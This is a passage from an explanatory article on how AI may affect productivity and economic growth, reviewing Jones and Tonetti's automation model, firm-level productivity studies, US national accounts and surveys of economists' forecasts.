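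The exact percentage depends heavily on the assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without automation. If the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the measured effect can disappear. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The share of TFP growth since 1950 attributed to automation was "essentially all" in that draft, around half in a summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), and 87% in the March draft. A large contribution from automation is plausible, but these figures can't establish its size.

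### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between research and output to the model. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are nearly the same whether firms eventually automate every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

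In the second case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in US computer manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones presents newer runs in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040. The income gain in the slow case rises only slightly, from 13% in the March draft to 15%.

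The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about double the US trend. Actual trend growth did not double that year, so the explosion is better read as coming about forty years after machines start improving at that speed. If they started in 2026, it would come in the mid-2060s.

Growth in the slow simulation stays slow only for the next few generations. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback, and growth eventually explodes if it exceeds one. It is about 2 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one, where growth eventually settles at 19% a year. An elasticity of 0.5, which Acemoglu uses in his model, would raise the 0.95 to about 1.3 by their approximate formula. The measure was above one in the January draft, yet that draft's projected income gain in 2060 was only 19%. The modest forecast for the next few decades is therefore much more robust than any conclusion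 about whether growth eventually explodes.

### The argument over the pace of automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, research improves every task through one common stock of ideas, whereas real firms would aim it at the bottlenecks. Weak links strengthen this objection, because the reward for automating slow tasks grows as those tasks take up a larger share of spending.

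Coey also points out that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Davidson and colleagues do model AI research separately, but they assume Cobb-Douglas production, so neither paper combines self-improving AI with an elasticity of 0.3. Coey accepts that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

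Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, accepts the model's structure but disputes its pace. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match human workers around 2030. He argues that AI began to learn across tasks only about a decade ago, too recently to affect data that end between 2017 and 2023. He also cites a newer version of the paper that uses an elasticity of 0.2, which would make weak links constrain growth even more. In his view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

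That last claim goes too far. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and when the elasticity is low, a shortage of energy holds back output just as a shortage of workers does. He is right that the speed of automation matters a great deal, but his forecast requires that speed to increase enormously. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. Cutting that to 1% by 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950 and about 4% in the computer industry.

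His evidence is mainly about cognitive work, where AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and he assumes that physical work will follow. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They show how long the last part of a physical task can take, even after machines have learned most of it. But they are only one technology, and today's AI learns far more generally than the software in those early cars did, so they don't settle the question.

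## Evidence from firms, national accounts and surveys of experts

If AI is raising productivity, the firms that use it should be the first to notice. Economists have looked for the effect by comparing firms' accounts and asking their executives about it.

### Gains inside firms

Directly comparing firms with and without AI would overstate its effect, because firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*. It is both a CEPR discussion paper and a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper uses an annual European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms, linked to the firms' financial statements.

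The researchers match each EU firm with US firms in the same sector that are similar in size, investment, innovation, management and financing. They then use the share of those US firms that use AI to predict whether the EU firm does. A German toolmaker might buy AI because it is having a good year, but that wouldn't affect whether toolmakers in Ohio use AI. So if EU firms with a higher predicted chance of using AI are also more productive, their own luck is unlikely to be the reason. Using this method, called an instrumental variable, they estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4% on average. Employment does not fall in the short run, wages are higher, and medium and large firms get most of the gain.

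The method is less able to rule out other factors that help similar firms in both Europe and the US. Well-managed, innovative firms would be more productive even without AI, and management and innovation are among the traits used to choose their US peers. Aldasoro and colleagues control for country, sector, year and firms' finances, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The survey also groups big data analytics with AI, so some of the gain may come from older software. The true effect of AI could well be below 4%.

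The 4% gain also applies only to firms that use AI, and it is a one-time gain rather than an increase in annual growth. In the survey, 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones used AI. If adopters produced 40% of the EU's output, the gain for the whole economy would be 1.6%.

For *Firm Data on AI*, an NBER working paper, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia (more than 5,000, according to their VoxEU summary in March). The US and UK surveys recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which helps to keep out the impostors who can overwhelm paid online surveys.

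About 69% of the firms use AI, but 89% of executives say it has had no effect on productivity over the past three years. The average gain over that period was 0.29%, according to FM magazine's *Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates*. Executives expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. US executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year. Since 60% of firms expect no effect and 37% expect a gain, those expecting a gain must expect nearly 4% on average.

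Executives predict that AI will raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the expected 1.4% productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. That half adds to GDP only if the workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere, which executives can't forecast. The survey also excludes firms that don't exist yet.

In the CEPR discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report larger gains. They surveyed 734 senior executives at US firms, mostly chief financial officers, and asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment. The difference between the two changes implies that AI raised labour productivity by about 0.6% in 2025, with an expected gain of 1.8% in 2026.

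| Study | Sample | Gain so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | About 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms | 4% at firms that use AI | – |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US executives | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |

When Baslandze and colleagues asked the executives directly about productivity, they gave higher figures than their own revenue and employment numbers implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest in a VoxEU column, *AI, productivity, and work*, that better products and smoother work take time to show up in revenue. Optimism among the executives would explain the gap equally well. A manager who sees staff write a report in an hour instead of a day may overlook that the firm sells no more reports than before.

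Even the lower figures may overstate the gain to the economy. The gains were most strongly associated with better products and with reaching more customers, some of whom would otherwise have bought from a rival. Firms credit AI with the extra revenue from these customers, but their rivals may not attribute the matching losses to it.

The European and US studies differ on where the gains come from. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute them to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the gain to capital deepening and most of the rest to TFP, measured from revenue. One reason may be that US firms mostly rent their AI. Subscriptions, services and training account for 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Accountants usually treat a subscription as a running cost, and the capital belongs to the companies that own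 the data centres. The distinction matters when comparing these gains with Acemoglu's 0.66%, which is a TFP figure, because a 4% gain that came entirely from extra capital would add nothing to TFP.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies*, part of CEPR's series, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) project AI's effects across 16 industries in 56 economies. They combine each industry's reliance on cognitive work with each country's mix of industries and readiness for AI. They conclude that advanced economies will probably gain more in the short run, which would widen the income gap with poorer countries.

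### AI investment and official productivity figures

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. National accounts add investment to GDP and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, US GDP rises by $40 million, whether or not the data centre proves useful.

Carpinelli and colleagues find in the US national accounts for 2025 that technology investment surged, but so did technology imports, and a sizeable share of the spending went to producers in places such as Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam. The investment still added to growth, though household consumption and the other usual sources remained important.

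Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), puts US spending on data centres and IT factories at 0.8% of GDP. If that share had doubled from 0.4% in a single year, the increase would have added about 0.4 percentage points to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If the share then stayed at 0.8%, the spending would add almost nothing to growth the following year.

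A working data centre also contributes to GDP through the services it sells. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a server rack that cost about $4.5 million rented for $6 million to $10 million a year in late 2025, so revenue can match the investment within a few quarters. But when the customer is another firm, the rent is a cost of production. It raises the cloud company's value added and lowers the customer's by the same amount, unless AI helps the customer produce more or save on something else. Business use of AI therefore raises GDP mainly through the productivity improvements that few executives have noticed.

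Official US figures show healthy productivity growth but no obvious break from trend. Labour productivity outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% during the quarter. Together, these figures imply an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. The 2.1% is the better guide because single quarters are volatile and first estimates often change.

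That growth is close to the 2.2% a year that Aghion and Bunel give for the digital boom of 1996 to 2007. It also casts doubt on the highest survey figure, because if AI had added 1.8 points over the year, everything else would have added only about 0.3. The executives were probably too optimistic, or many of their gains came at the expense of other firms.

The same figure is little help in telling the more moderate estimates apart. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in it, and other influences could mask even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points. Investment in data centres also raises labour productivity, as does strong demand that keeps existing staff busier.

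### Why current data can't settle the long run

Economic growth can stay close to its usual rate for years before it explodes. In the earlier example, where output becomes infinite in year 50, growth rises from 2% to only 2.2% after five years and 2.5% after ten. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to technology.

A surge in productivity would be just as hard to interpret. Growth of 4% a year until 2030 could be the start of explosive growth or a temporary boost like the digital boom.

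Firm surveys have a different limitation. In the growth models, growth explodes only if automation passes a threshold, and much depends on research in AI software and chips, which a small number of companies carry out. Baslandze and colleagues deliberately studied typical firms instead of AI producers, and an accounting firm's experience with a chatbot is little evidence of how much the chatbot's maker has sped up its own research. The executives also looked at most three years ahead and judged how they would use AI in their present business, not what would happen if machines could run most of it.

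Current data can rule out forecasts that growth would have accelerated by now, but not forecasts that it will accelerate in the 2030s. Expert judgement is therefore the main source of numbers for later decades.

### What economists expect

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, CEPR and the Centre for Macroeconomics, a UK research centre, asked their panel of economists how AI would affect global growth over the coming decade. VoxEU reported 27 answers. Of the panel, 64% expected growth to rise to 4–6% a year, and 36% expected no significant effect. Most had little confidence in their answers. Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles thought AI might add about half a percentage point but would probably not change the long-run trend. The poll is mainly of historical interest, since the panel was small and the question included no assumption about how capable AI would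 become.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) address that second problem in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave an overall forecast of US growth and separate forecasts for three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. The paper's co-authors include Basil Halperin, who helped build the explosion model, and Philip Trammell.

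In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

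| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% is very low for a world where machines can do most work as cheaply as people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists' reasons include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, which would lower annual growth by roughly half a percentage point. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2029, but a weaker one for the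 late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly 20 years to adopt the technology.

The survey covered growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, so its results may leave out part of AI's effect, such as a burst of growth in the 2030s. An economist who expected AI to double incomes by 2040 and then stop adding to growth could still give a low forecast for 2045–49.

The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. This is consistent with the growth models, whose results depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution and diminishing returns to research. However, when they pooled the forecasts to compare them, they capped growth at 10%, although some experts predicted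 much more, so the method provides little evidence about explosive growth in particular.

The economists who took part may not be typical of their profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that took eight hours on average, and the final sample included only 121 economists and AI experts. The economists in the sample were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for any greater interest in AI among those who took part.

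According to a more urgent public statement issued in July 2026, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Korinek was one of the statement's four organisers. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Forbes (2026) soon counted close to 1,800 endorsements.

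Acemoglu also signed the statement. It describes what "may" and "could" happen without giving probabilities, so someone who expects small gains can sign it as a precaution. His comment on it was about redirecting AI to benefit workers. The signatures show that many leading economists take a transformation seriously enough to prepare for it, but not how likely they think it is.

Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the forecast date had moved up to 2047. Adoption has also been quick. The 2023 VoxEU column cited a McKinsey forecast that about 70% of companies would use some form of AI by 2030, and 69% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were already using it by January 2026. That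 comparison is loose, because their survey covers only four rich countries and adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. A US Census Bureau survey, for example, found that only 18% of businesses were using AI in December 2025.

Forecasts of the economic consequences have a different record. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation put 47% of US jobs at risk within a decade or two, but job losses so far have come nowhere near that share. The record is therefore a better reason to raise the 14% chance of rapid progress than to raise the growth forecasts that go with it. Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their forecasts imply that expected growth in 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%.
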